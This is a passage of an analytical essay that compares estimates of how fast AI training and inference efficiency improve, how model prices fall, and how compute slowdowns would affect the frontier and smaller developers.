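The slope k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the model's methods and data. The data include four models from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Meta used much the same methods and data within a generation, so differences in capability between those models should come mostly from compute. The average slope is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability. For comparison, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 on this scale, which is an earlier version of the one used for ECI.

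The next step is to subtract k ln F from the capability of every model, which leaves b. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The extra compute that would have had the same effect is

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9

so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

This figure is roughly consistent with the reported growth in compute. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, so methods would explain a little over half of the rise. To explain the remaining 0.25 units, compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year, which is close to the fivefold growth reported in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

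But the estimate is very sensitive to k, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The first two Llama generations give gains of fivefold and fourfold a year. Llama 3.1, where more compute seems to have helped less, gives 20-fold. The estimates range from no gain to 50-fold a year when the uncertainty within each generation is included. The slope comes from only 12 models, all Meta's, and the method applies it to every other company.

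The result also depends on which models represent the state of the art. Some models reached the frontier mainly by using a lot of compute. If we instead follow the models with the highest b at each date, the central estimate rises to ninefold a year. Both versions assume that k is constant, so they can't account for innovations whose benefit grows with scale.

### Why catching up is faster

MIRI estimated a much faster rate using data from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, it listed the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The median slope is a 16-fold fall in compute a year, and an average that gives more weight to the scores with better data is about 60-fold.

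The slopes for individual scores range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, because many of the lines pass through only a handful of models. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extending that difference to a full year gives a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million. But the field did not become five times more efficient in a month, and the difference mostly reflects how the two companies trained their models. Such cases affect the median less than the average. MIRI's overall guess for the coming year is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

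MIRI calls this catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Progress at the frontier is the gain in capability that better methods bring to the largest training runs. To measure that gain in terms of compute, we would need to know how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's best model. Usually nobody has done that training run, so researchers have to extrapolate.

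*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) likewise distinguishes how much more compute old methods need to match new ones from how much less new methods need to match old ones. These two measures can differ more than tenfold for LSTMs and Transformers, whose gap grows with scale.

Developers catching up to a leading model have several advantages. They can distil the model or train on its output, and they know that the capability is achievable. The first model to reach a score may also have used far more compute than necessary, which makes the next one look like a breakthrough. But scale-dependent improvements can make progress faster at the frontier than in small models.

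Mertens and colleagues illustrate how much the choice of models matters. Among major developers, the least compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold in about two years. When small developers are included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Microsoft's models use compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers' models, while DeepSeek's are only 2.3 times as efficient. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on synthetic text, and their compute totals exclude the compute used to produce that text.

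Estimates also depend on the capability level chosen as the threshold, and for image recognition they could vary about tenfold, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. Early models could reach an easy threshold with a modest increase in compute, so little of the progress is attributed to better methods. Nearly all of it is attributed to better methods when the threshold is hard, because old methods may be almost unable to reach it.

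### The gain from reasoning models

Reasoning training was a large improvement that arrived within a few months, so a steady yearly rate describes it poorly. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model's benchmark score. It fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to benchmark scores in OpenAI's GPT series, then finds the point on the curve that matches the reasoning model's score. By this method, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond.

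Estimates from two mathematics tests and several other pairs of models suggest that the gain from reasoning is equivalent, on average, to around a tenfold increase in training compute, with a range from 1 to 100. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute. Comparisons between versions of Claude suggest that about half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from the training and half from letting the model write more before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended reasoning, so the extra compute needed to run the model offsets part of the saving in training compute.

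The original identification problem also affects this estimate. OpenAI improved its methods between GPT generations, and the fitted curve includes those gains in the effect of compute. This makes the curve too steep and the estimate of the extra compute needed to match o1 too low. The choice of tests may instead make the estimate too high, because mathematics and science questions with definite answers suit reasoning training. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement.

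Combining this gain with an older estimate could explain why the recent rates are so much higher. A tenfold gain over two years is about 3.2-fold a year. Multiplied by the threefold yearly rate for pretraining, that would give nearly tenfold a year, though only on tasks where reasoning helps. Extending that rate into the future would assume another tenfold gain from reasoning every two years.

### What the headline rates combine

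Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that popular estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress agree by coincidence. Ho and colleagues' estimate, Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year and an estimate based on falling prices all imply halving times of six to eight months. Their agreement is weak evidence for any one rate because the first is based on loss on fixed collections of text, the second may include improvements in how companies run their hardware, and the third concerns the cost of using models.

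Byrnes divides progress into five kinds:

- changes to the core learning algorithm,
- techniques that make long texts practical,
- optimisations for particular hardware,
- better data, including distillation,
- changes such as reasoning training that are hard to express as efficiency.

He argues that they should not all continue at the same exponential rate. Hardware optimisation, for example, has a ceiling, because a chip can't exceed its maximum capacity. A commenter's figures suggest that companies used 30% of their chips' capacity in a 2019 training run and 39% when training Llama 4 in 2025. Engineers worked hard to keep chips busy as clusters grew, but that work produced little of the growth in efficiency.

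Amodei's fourfold rate would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years, which Byrnes finds implausible for algorithms alone. However, Amodei was describing the current rate and thought progress had been slower earlier. Byrnes checks the claim against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, learning algorithms 5, optimisations 2.5 and better data 8. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. The total is reasonably firm, but he chose the four factors to be consistent with his argument, so they can't be used to confirm it.

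Byrnes also thinks that much of the rate found by Ho and colleagues comes from two scale-dependent changes, the switch to Transformers and the correction of Kaplan's ratio. Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 study and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reviewed the same evidence for Epoch AI later that month and accepts much of the criticism. At tenfold a year, the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would imply a million-fold gain in efficiency, and the two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Ho thinks better data explains much of the difference, and he now considers "algorithmic progress" a misleading name.

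Ho does not conclude that the measured gains are false. Training on another model's outputs can save much compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance while using 3% of the teacher's training compute. But some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find rapid progress. The scale-dependent changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified amount to only 2.23-fold a year. Ho also notes that capabilities improved during the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than gains from scale. His best guess is about tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

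Byrnes and Ho disagree about the rate, but they largely agree that it doesn't measure a steady flow of new algorithms. They also discuss different measures. Better training data helps much more on benchmarks than on the loss for a fixed collection of Wikipedia text, which may be one reason benchmark-based estimates are higher than the 2024 estimate.

Tadepalli (2026) finds in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates of efficiency progress still differ by an order of magnitude. He simulated whether automated AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed supply of compute and human researchers. It kept accelerating in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates, but in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

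### The estimates compared

The ranges below are not directly comparable. Those for Ho and colleagues and both *Rosetta Stone* rows are based on 95% intervals, the one marked 80% is subjective, and the others show how the result varies between methods or models.

| Source | Quantity measured | Period | Gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining compute for a given loss | 2012–2023 | 2.7× a year (1.8–6.3×) | Compute and methods rose together |
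| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Compute for a given capability, frontier models | Up to 2025 | 6× a year (1–50×) | Effect of compute comes from 12 Llama models |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | The same, models with the best methods | Up to 2025 | 9× a year (3–40×) | Same 12 models |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress on MMLU-Pro | 2022–2025 | 7.5× in total, about 3.5× a year | One benchmark and uncertain compute figures |
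| MIRI | Least compute for an existing capability | 2023–2025 | 16–60× a year | Few models per score, and teachers' compute left out |
| Epoch AI | Pretraining compute equivalent to reasoning training | 2024–2025 | About 10× once (1–100×) | Tests favour reasoning, and answers use more compute |
| Epoch AI | Training compute for a given capability, all stages | Early 2026 | 10× a year (80%: 2–50×) | Personal judgement |

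## Prices as evidence of efficiency

AI companies rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model, but they do publish what they charge for it. Prices are an indirect measure of efficiency, and they concern the running of models, not their training. A model uses about two operations per active parameter for each token, so the price of completing a task is roughly

price per task ≈ T × 2N × (h/u) × m

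T is the number of tokens the model processes, and N is its number of active parameters. The cost of one operation on a chip running at full speed is h, and u is the share of the chip's capacity that the company uses. The markup, m, is the price divided by the cost. Changing any of these five changes the price, but only N measures the model's size.

Suppose the price per token falls tenfold while the number of tokens per answer rises tenfold. The table gives two ways this could happen.

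| | Active parameters | Price per million tokens | Tokens per answer | Price per answer | Operations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 billion | $10 | 1,000 | 1 cent | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| New model, a tenth of the size | 10 billion | $1 | 10,000 | 1 cent | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| New model, same size, cheaper chips and lower markup | 100 billion | $1 | 10,000 | 1 cent | 2 × 10¹⁵ |

If the price per token falls by 90% but each answer uses ten times as many tokens, the customer pays the same for an answer. That answer takes as much computation as before if the model also shrank by 90%, but ten times as much if the model stayed the same size. Someone who saw only the prices and token counts couldn't tell which had happened.

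Even the price per token is an average of several prices. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding tasks at Kimi K3's list prices. At least 90% of the tokens were cached input (text the model had already processed), but output tokens made up half the cost or slightly more. These figures imply that an output token costs about 50 times as much as a cached one.

### Token prices at a fixed score

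In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Epoch AI measured how quickly the token price of reaching a given benchmark score fell. For each score, such as GPT-4's on GPQA Diamond, it listed every model that reached the score at a lower price than any earlier model had, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices. Across six benchmarks and many scores, prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

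Prices fell unevenly over time as well as across tasks. Matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024, and the fitted line gives a fall of 40-fold a year. But nearly all of the drop had happened by May 2024, when Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash brought the price to $0.13. The steepest line, for GPT-4o's score on the same test, is based on only four models released within seven months. The price fell about 60-fold in that time, mostly because of one small model, Microsoft's Phi 4, and the same pace over a full year would be roughly 900-fold. When Epoch AI left out all data from before 2024, the median rate rose to 200-fold a year. That could be a real acceleration, but short periods also make extreme yearly rates more likely.

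Epoch AI excluded reasoning models because they generate many more tokens. For the remaining models, the cost of running a whole benchmark fell about as fast as the token price. The two rates differed most where one was 200-fold a year and the other 400-fold. Epoch AI did not try to estimate how much each cause contributed to the declines, and it found no clear evidence that shrinking profit margins explained them.

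### The price of running a whole benchmark

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, brought reasoning models back in by multiplying token prices by the number of tokens each model used. The prices come from archived copies of the Artificial Analysis website between April 2024 and November 2025, and the token counts from Epoch AI. The largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. The others are a set of competition mathematics problems called OTIS Mock AIME, and SWE-bench Verified, with only 21 prices for 19 models. For each benchmark they fitted

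ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × log-odds of the score + β₂t

where t is time in years. At a fixed score, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. The main fit leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price.

The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on the mathematics problems (5.3 to 25.9). The paper summarises these rates as 5- to 10-fold. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is 4.7-fold, but its interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price may not have fallen. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year among the highest-scoring models and 1.7-fold among the lowest-scoring.

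Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are so far below Epoch AI's. They count tokens, they have nearly ten times as many models per fit, and they start after the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. The last reason is doubtful, since Epoch AI found that prices fell faster after January 2024 than before. Fitting all scores together probably accounts for some of the gap, because it averages the steep price declines at high scores with the shallow ones at low scores.

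### Taking out competition and hardware

To estimate how much of the fall came from better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues turned to open-weight models. Any company can host these, so competition should already hold their prices close to the cost of the hardware, leaving little markup to cut. The price of a given score from open-weight models fell 4.60-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.68-fold on the mathematics problems. They then assumed that the hardware cost of a given amount of computation falls 30% a year, and removed that part:

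4.60 × 0.70 = 3.22

4.68 × 0.70 = 3.28

The paper estimates that algorithms contribute a factor of about three a year. It divides the rate for all models by the rate for open-weight models to get the part it attributes to competition.

| Benchmark | Total yearly fall | Competition | Hardware | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.32× | 1.15× | 1.43× | 3.22× |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.66× | 2.49× | 1.43× | 3.28× |

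The total is the product of the last three columns. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 70% of the fall in price on GPQA Diamond but 48% on the mathematics problems. The difference comes entirely from competition, the least certain of the three factors because the intervals for all models and for open-weight models overlap heavily.

The hardware step makes a small error by multiplying by 0.70, which treats cost as falling 30% a year. The source it cites reports that performance per dollar rises 30% a year, which is a 23% fall in cost. Dividing by 1.3 instead gives 3.5-fold and 3.6-fold.

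A larger uncertainty is whether operations per dollar is the right measure of hardware, since memory and the links between chips also limit how fast a model runs. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much of this work. If hardware improvements also raised the work done per operation 1.8-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, the yearly gain from hardware would be about 2.3-fold, leaving a twofold gain from algorithms.

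The choice of models matters as much. When the fit includes every open-weight model, rather than only those that improved on price or score, the remainder for GPQA Diamond is 0.85, meaning that the cost of a given score rose slightly after accounting for hardware. Gundlach and colleagues reply that developers of the other models had different goals, such as speed, and weren't trying to get the cheapest possible score on this test. The intervals around the threefold estimate are also wide, running from 1.5 to 6.8 and from 1.4 to 7.9.

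"Algorithms" here means whatever is left over, including smaller models, mixture-of-experts designs, better data, distillation, hosts' fuller use of their chips, and cuts in hosts' markup. The figure matches the threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues found for training compute, but the two measure different things, so the match doesn't confirm either. The paper also cites an experiment by Saad-Falcon and colleagues that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency with hardware held constant. That gain seems to cover all of 2023 to 2025, which would make it less than twofold a year.

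### Why the best models cost more to run

While the price of any given score fell, the cost of running the highest-scoring model at the time on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both can happen at once, because if computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly higher score takes 100 times as much, setting a new record costs ten times more. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2024.

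Some benchmark progress therefore comes from spending more to run models. Among the most cost-effective models, the log-odds of a correct answer on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 once Gundlach and colleagues held the price of the run constant. The reduction was smaller on the other two benchmarks. Among the seven models that set new records on GPQA Diamond, the rate was 1.00 whether or not price was held constant, but seven models are too few to separate the effect of price from that of time.

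The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the same concern about METR's time horizons. He estimates that over seven years the number of parameters grew 4,000-fold and tokens per task about 100,000-fold, so the cost of the best performance may have grown exponentially despite large efficiency gains. But he adds that if tasks become three times longer each year and the cost of doing them with AI also triples, the cost of AI relative to human labour stays the same. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that something like this has happened. It estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the horizon has grown. So a rising cost per task mostly reflects longer tasks, which, as Epoch AI notes, often need more steps however good the model is.

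### Price series from late 2026

Emberson and Roodman's *The plunging price of thought*, as summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* (September 2026), estimates that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall each year. Part of the saving can come from shorter answers. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on a set of hard mathematics problems, and eight months later GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million, according to Epoch AI data relayed in gu-log's blog post *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026).

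Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price per token fell much more slowly, by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or a factor of 1.7, between January 2025 and July 2026. He matched 21,024 list prices to a capability scale built from benchmark scores and estimated monthly price changes at constant capability. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found similar rates over a longer period, with token prices halving every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

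Companies seldom cut the price of a model they already sell. An index that followed each model's own price, as official statistics do for software, would have fallen only 7% a year. The average list price in Zhu's data rose slightly, so the whole quality-adjusted decline came from new models that offered more capability for similar money. The decline came in steps, and half of it occurred in two months of 2025, when DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and the small versions of GPT-5 entered the data. Quality-adjusted prices did not fall measurably from January to July 2026.

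Such an index has the same problem with units as every capability scale. Zhu removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. This hardly changed the ranking of the models (the correlation was 0.998), but it reduced the index's yearly fall from 59% to 32% in the version that takes each capability estimate at face value.

Averaging over the whole market explains only part of the gap between 1.7-fold and 13-fold. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed capability, as Epoch AI does, and its token price fell just 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year. The rest of the gap could come from different periods, different thresholds, or falling token counts, which a price per token doesn't reflect. Zhu's index of the price per completed task does account for token counts, but all its intervals include zero, so that price could have risen or fallen. The index also applies token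 counts measured once, in mid-2026, to all earlier months, and it covers only 14 of the 87 models that define Epoch AI's cost frontier, too few to test the 13-fold estimate.

### How much of the fall is smaller models

Token prices follow size fairly closely when everything else is the same. Meta released three sizes of Llama 3.1 on one day in July 2024, and many companies hosted them on similar chips. Epoch AI's data give these prices:

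| Model | Price per million tokens | Price per billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | $0.10 | 1.3 cents |
| Llama 3.1 70B | $0.72 | 1.0 cents |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $3.50 | 0.9 cents |

The link between price and parameter count is much weaker over time. The price of Llama 2 13B fell from $0.35 to $0.22 per million tokens between December 2023 and April 2024, though its parameter count stayed the same.

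The fall in the price of a given score is also hard to reconcile with the densing law of Xiao and colleagues, under which the model size needed for a given capability falls about 11-fold a year. If token use had stayed constant, smaller models alone should have cut the cost of a score about 11-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found only about a threefold annual fall after excluding the effects of hardware and competition. Both findings could be right if models of a given capability used three to four times as many tokens each year, as small reasoning models might. Alternatively, the size needed may have fallen more slowly on these harder benchmarks. Testing these explanations would require parameter and token counts for the same models.

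Prices are an even weaker guide to training efficiency. When a developer overtrains a small model, customers see a lower price and a gain in efficiency, although the developer needed more training compute to reach the same capability.

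## Forecasting both trends in one model

Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency run from about threefold to 16-fold or more. A simple model is enough to find out which forecasts depend on that choice:

K = k × ln(A × C)

K is the best model's capability, measured in ECI points, C is its training compute, and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. The constant k is the number of points gained when effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The forecasting model uses a logarithm because ECI has risen by roughly the same amount each time compute has grown by a given factor.

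### The frontier, the cost of a fixed capability and the lag

If compute grows by a factor of c each year and efficiency by a factor of a, effective compute grows by a factor of a × c, and the frontier rises by k × (ln a + ln c) points a year.

A fixed capability requires a fixed value of A × C, so the compute needed to reach it falls by a factor of a each year, regardless of how fast the largest training runs grow.

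A developer who uses the same methods with a fraction f of the frontier's compute is k × ln(1/f) points behind. Dividing this gap by the frontier's yearly rise gives the lag in years:

lag = ln(1/f)/(ln a + ln c)

Since k cancels out, the lag doesn't depend on the units of the index.

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rises 14 points a year, and training compute has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency grows threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold, so k, the points gained per unit of log effective compute, is 14/ln 15, or 5.2. If compute then stopped growing, better methods alone would add 5.2 × ln 3, or 5.7 points a year. If efficiency instead grows 16-fold a year, k is 3.2, but better methods alone would add 8.9 points a year.

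| Efficiency gain a year | k | Points a year if compute stops growing | Lag with 1% of frontier compute | Time for a fixed budget, 1% of today's largest run, to match today's frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.2 | 5.7 | 1.70 years | 4.2 years |
| 6× | 4.1 | 7.4 | 1.35 years | 2.6 years |
| 10× | 3.6 | 8.2 | 1.18 years | 2.0 years |
| 16× | 3.2 | 8.9 | 1.05 years | 1.7 years |

The second-to-last column describes a developer that always has 1% of the frontier's compute, so its runs also grow fivefold a year. The last column describes a developer whose budget never grows, so better methods have to make up the whole hundredfold difference. Forecasts for this second developer depend much more on the rate of efficiency gains.

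A halt in compute growth would also slow the growth of METR's time horizon. At four to four and a half index points per doubling, the horizon would double every 8 to 10 months in the threefold case, where the index rises by 5.7 points a year, and every 5 to 6 months in the 16-fold case, where it rises by 8.9. If compute growth slowed to twofold a year instead of stopping, the index would rise by 9.3 points a year in the threefold case and 11.1 in the 16-fold case.

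The slope of 14 points a year may already be too low. Globaia, a dashboard that redraws data from Epoch AI and others, puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 points in November 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the frontier has risen by about 19 points a year since then. With that slope, progress after a halt would be 7.7 or 12 points a year instead of 5.7 or 8.9, but the lags would stay the same. Two models are weak evidence for a new trend, though, and the latest jump may be a one-off.

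### Testing the split

Measuring k directly is one way to test the split between compute and efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) regresses ECI on the logarithm of training compute and finds a slope of about 6.5. With ECI rising 14 points a year and compute growing fivefold, this slope would mean that efficiency grows only 1.7-fold a year, and that ECI would rise just 3.5 points a year if compute stopped growing.

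That slope is probably too high, because the regression doesn't control for date and so attributes some of the gain from methods to compute. A regression on frontier models alone would give a slope of 14/ln 5, or 8.7, whatever the true split between compute and methods. The comparison of Llama models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* largely avoids this problem. Roughly converted to today's scale, its slope is about 4.3, which implies that efficiency improves fivefold a year.

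Observed lags provide another test. Rearranging the formula for the lag gives

a = (1/f)^(1/lag)/c

If a developer with 1% of the frontier's compute is 1.7 years behind, efficiency grows threefold a year; a lag of 1.05 years implies 16-fold growth. The test requires a good estimate of f, the developer's fraction of the frontier's compute, and one is rarely available. Open-weight reasoning models, for example, took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which implies a gain of about fivefold a year if their developers had a tenth of the frontier's compute, but more than 130-fold if they had a hundredth.

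Distillation makes the test harder to interpret. Suppose efficiency grows threefold a year, so a developer with 1% of the compute should be 24 points behind. If training on a stronger model's outputs adds six points, the gap shrinks to 18 points and the lag to 1.27 years. The formula would then give efficiency growth of 7.5-fold a year. A forecast based on that figure would predict gains of 7.8 points a year if compute stopped growing, instead of the correct 5.7.

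Leading companies also keep some of their methods secret, which biases the test in the other direction. If followers have worse methods as well as less compute, they lag further behind, and efficiency seems to grow more slowly than it does. The cleanest evidence would come from a single company that trained models of several sizes from scratch with its current methods, without using a teacher model for the small ones, and compared each with the company's earlier flagship models.

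### When efficiency depends on the size of the run

So far, the model assumes that methods would keep improving at the same rate if compute stopped growing. But controlled experiments suggest that some improvements give larger gains in larger runs. To include this, let efficiency grow with compute as well as time:

A = aᵗ × (C/C₀)ˢ

Here t is the number of years since a base year, C₀ is the frontier's compute in that year, and s describes how strongly efficiency depends on scale. Efficiency at the frontier now appears to grow by a factor of a × cˢ each year, but only the factor a would remain if compute stopped growing.

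With s = 0.5 and fivefold growth in compute, cˢ is 2.24, close to the 2.23-fold yearly gain from the scale-dependent changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified. If efficiency appears to grow threefold a year, a is 3/2.24, or 1.34, and a halt leaves 1.5 points a year instead of 5.7. If efficiency appears to grow 16-fold a year, a halt leaves 6.3 points a year instead of 8.9.

Small developers would also be further behind, because they would have less compute and get less out of each unit. With 1% of frontier compute, the lag would rise from 1.7 to 2.6 years in the threefold case. The compute needed for a fixed capability would fall only 1.2-fold a year, much less than the threefold gain seen at the frontier. Researchers have usually found that catching up is faster than the frontier estimates imply. This is some evidence against a large s, but distillation could be hiding the effect.

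Cunningham and colleagues give a more extreme example in an appendix. They compare the usual assumption, that capability is A × T, with

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute and capability is on a scale without the logarithm. Better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. If T is 100, raising A from 25 to 100 quadruples capability from 2,500 to 10,000, but raising A further does nothing until someone trains a larger model.

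Suppose A is already larger than T and compute grows fivefold a year. Capability is then T², so it grows 25-fold a year. A researcher who assumed the usual formula would divide out the growth in compute and conclude that efficiency was also growing fivefold. If the index was rising 14 points a year, they would expect it to keep rising by seven points a year after compute stopped growing, but it would actually stop rising immediately.

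Cunningham and colleagues say that Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that the usual formula is wrong, which is too strong given how small the models in those experiments were. Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason why a halt might do less damage than the extreme formula implies. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to train ever larger models. If compute were scarce for a long time, they would have more reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic groups already do.

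### When research itself needs compute

Compute growth could also matter because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build a model in which this is the only input to better algorithms. METR's time horizon, Y, depends on effective compute, and efficiency improves at a rate that depends on E, the compute used for experiments:

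Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A positive β means that improvements get harder to find as efficiency rises, and λ describes how much extra experimental compute helps. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experimental compute both grow in line with a developer's total research compute. Since the horizon and research compute had both grown at roughly constant rates since 2019, they conclude that the horizon must be a power law in effective compute, and that

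growth rate of the horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth. If compute stops growing, the horizon eventually does too.

They tested the power law on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains models of several sizes trained with much the same methods. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores and measured those for Llama directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, and 95% after they adjusted for how well each model's parameters and data were balanced. The curve flattened slightly at the top, and two families are a small sample. The results are also consistent with any other model with a constant slope, so they don't show that research depends only on compute.

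Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, which grows at about the historical rate until around 2028 and then slows. The slowdown moves the forecast date when models complete half of all month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the growth they require comes after the slowdown.

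The projection used a doubling time of seven months, but the horizon has since grown faster, and METR's November 2026 figure is 3.6 months. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is already about 40 hours, so two more doublings would bring it to about a working month (167 hours). At the current pace, models would reach that in the first half of 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The delay could still apply to longer tasks.

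Even in their model, a complete halt in compute growth would not stop progress at once. Their proportional rule describes the rate at which growth settles, and growth settles quickly only while compute is growing fast. t years after the halt, ln A grows at a rate of g/(1 + βgt), where g is the rate at the moment of the halt. If β is 1, doubling efficiency halves the rate at which the same research compute improves it. In the threefold case, the index would then be rising 5.7 points a year at the halt, 2.7 after one year and 0.9 after five.

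The result also weakens when Whitfill and colleagues, in an appendix, combine human researchers' labour with experimental compute. If the two count equally and the number of researchers keeps doubling every year, growth after a halt settles at about 1.7 points a year. But they point out that a company that stops buying chips may also stop hiring.

| How efficiency improves | Points a year after a halt, 3× case | Points a year after a halt, 16× case |
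|---|---|---|
| Independently of compute | 5.7 | 8.9 |
| Partly through larger runs (s = 0.5) | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| Only through research compute | falls towards 0 | falls towards 0 |

All these versions can reproduce the same steady rise of 14 points a year, as long as compute keeps growing fivefold. We therefore can't determine which one is right using data from years of steady growth.

### Whether smaller developers catch up

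*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a frontier developer that spends exponentially more on training with a smaller one whose spending stays fixed. Both benefit equally from cheaper chips and better algorithms. Whether the smaller developer catches up depends on the measure of capability.

If the measure has an upper limit, the gap always closes in the long run, because both developers end up close to the limit. Fogelson and colleagues call such measures "meek". For measures with no limit, they assume fairly regular growth, and the gap closes only if the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Otherwise the measure is "mighty", and the gap persists or widens.

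The double logarithm is the borderline because, when two amounts of compute grow exponentially at different rates, the ratio between their logarithms approaches a constant. Taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference, so the gap neither closes nor grows.

In the joint model, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, which is much faster than the borderline. If we ignore falling chip prices, a developer with a fixed budget falls behind by another k × ln 5 points each year. In the threefold case, that is 8.3 points, and its lag grows by about seven months a year. In the 16-fold case, it is 5.1 points, and the lag grows by about four months a year.

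On a single benchmark, the same two developers can appear to converge. The table uses the threefold case. Both developers start at the same capability, 20 index points below the difficulty of a benchmark whose slope is 0.1 per point.

| Year | Gap in index points | Frontier developer's score | Smaller developer's score | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% | 12% | 0 |
| 2 | 17 | 69% | 30% | 39 |
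| 4 | 33 | 97% | 57% | 40 |
| 8 | 67 | over 99.9% | 93% | 7 |

Fogelson and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on what people want from the model. A software engineer who wants reliable code for tasks of a few hours gains little from a larger model beyond a certain point, because no success rate can exceed 100%. An engineer who wants to delegate the longest possible task will keep benefiting from larger models.

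Even on a fixed task, whether capability grows exponentially depends on how people value reliability. Under the usual scaling laws, halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. Going from 98% to 99% hardly changes the success rate, but it halves the number of failures, which could be worth a great deal where failures are expensive.

Fogelson and colleagues argue that if a dangerous capability has a practical ceiling, many developers will eventually reach it, so regulating a few leading companies won't be enough. If it has no ceiling, the strongest versions will probably stay with those who can afford the largest runs. But their results concern the long run, and if the gap takes eight years to close, that may be too late to matter to a regulator. They also assume that the larger and smaller developer gain equally from new algorithms. Scale-dependent methods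 would put the smaller one further behind, while distillation would help it catch up.

### When AI speeds up the research

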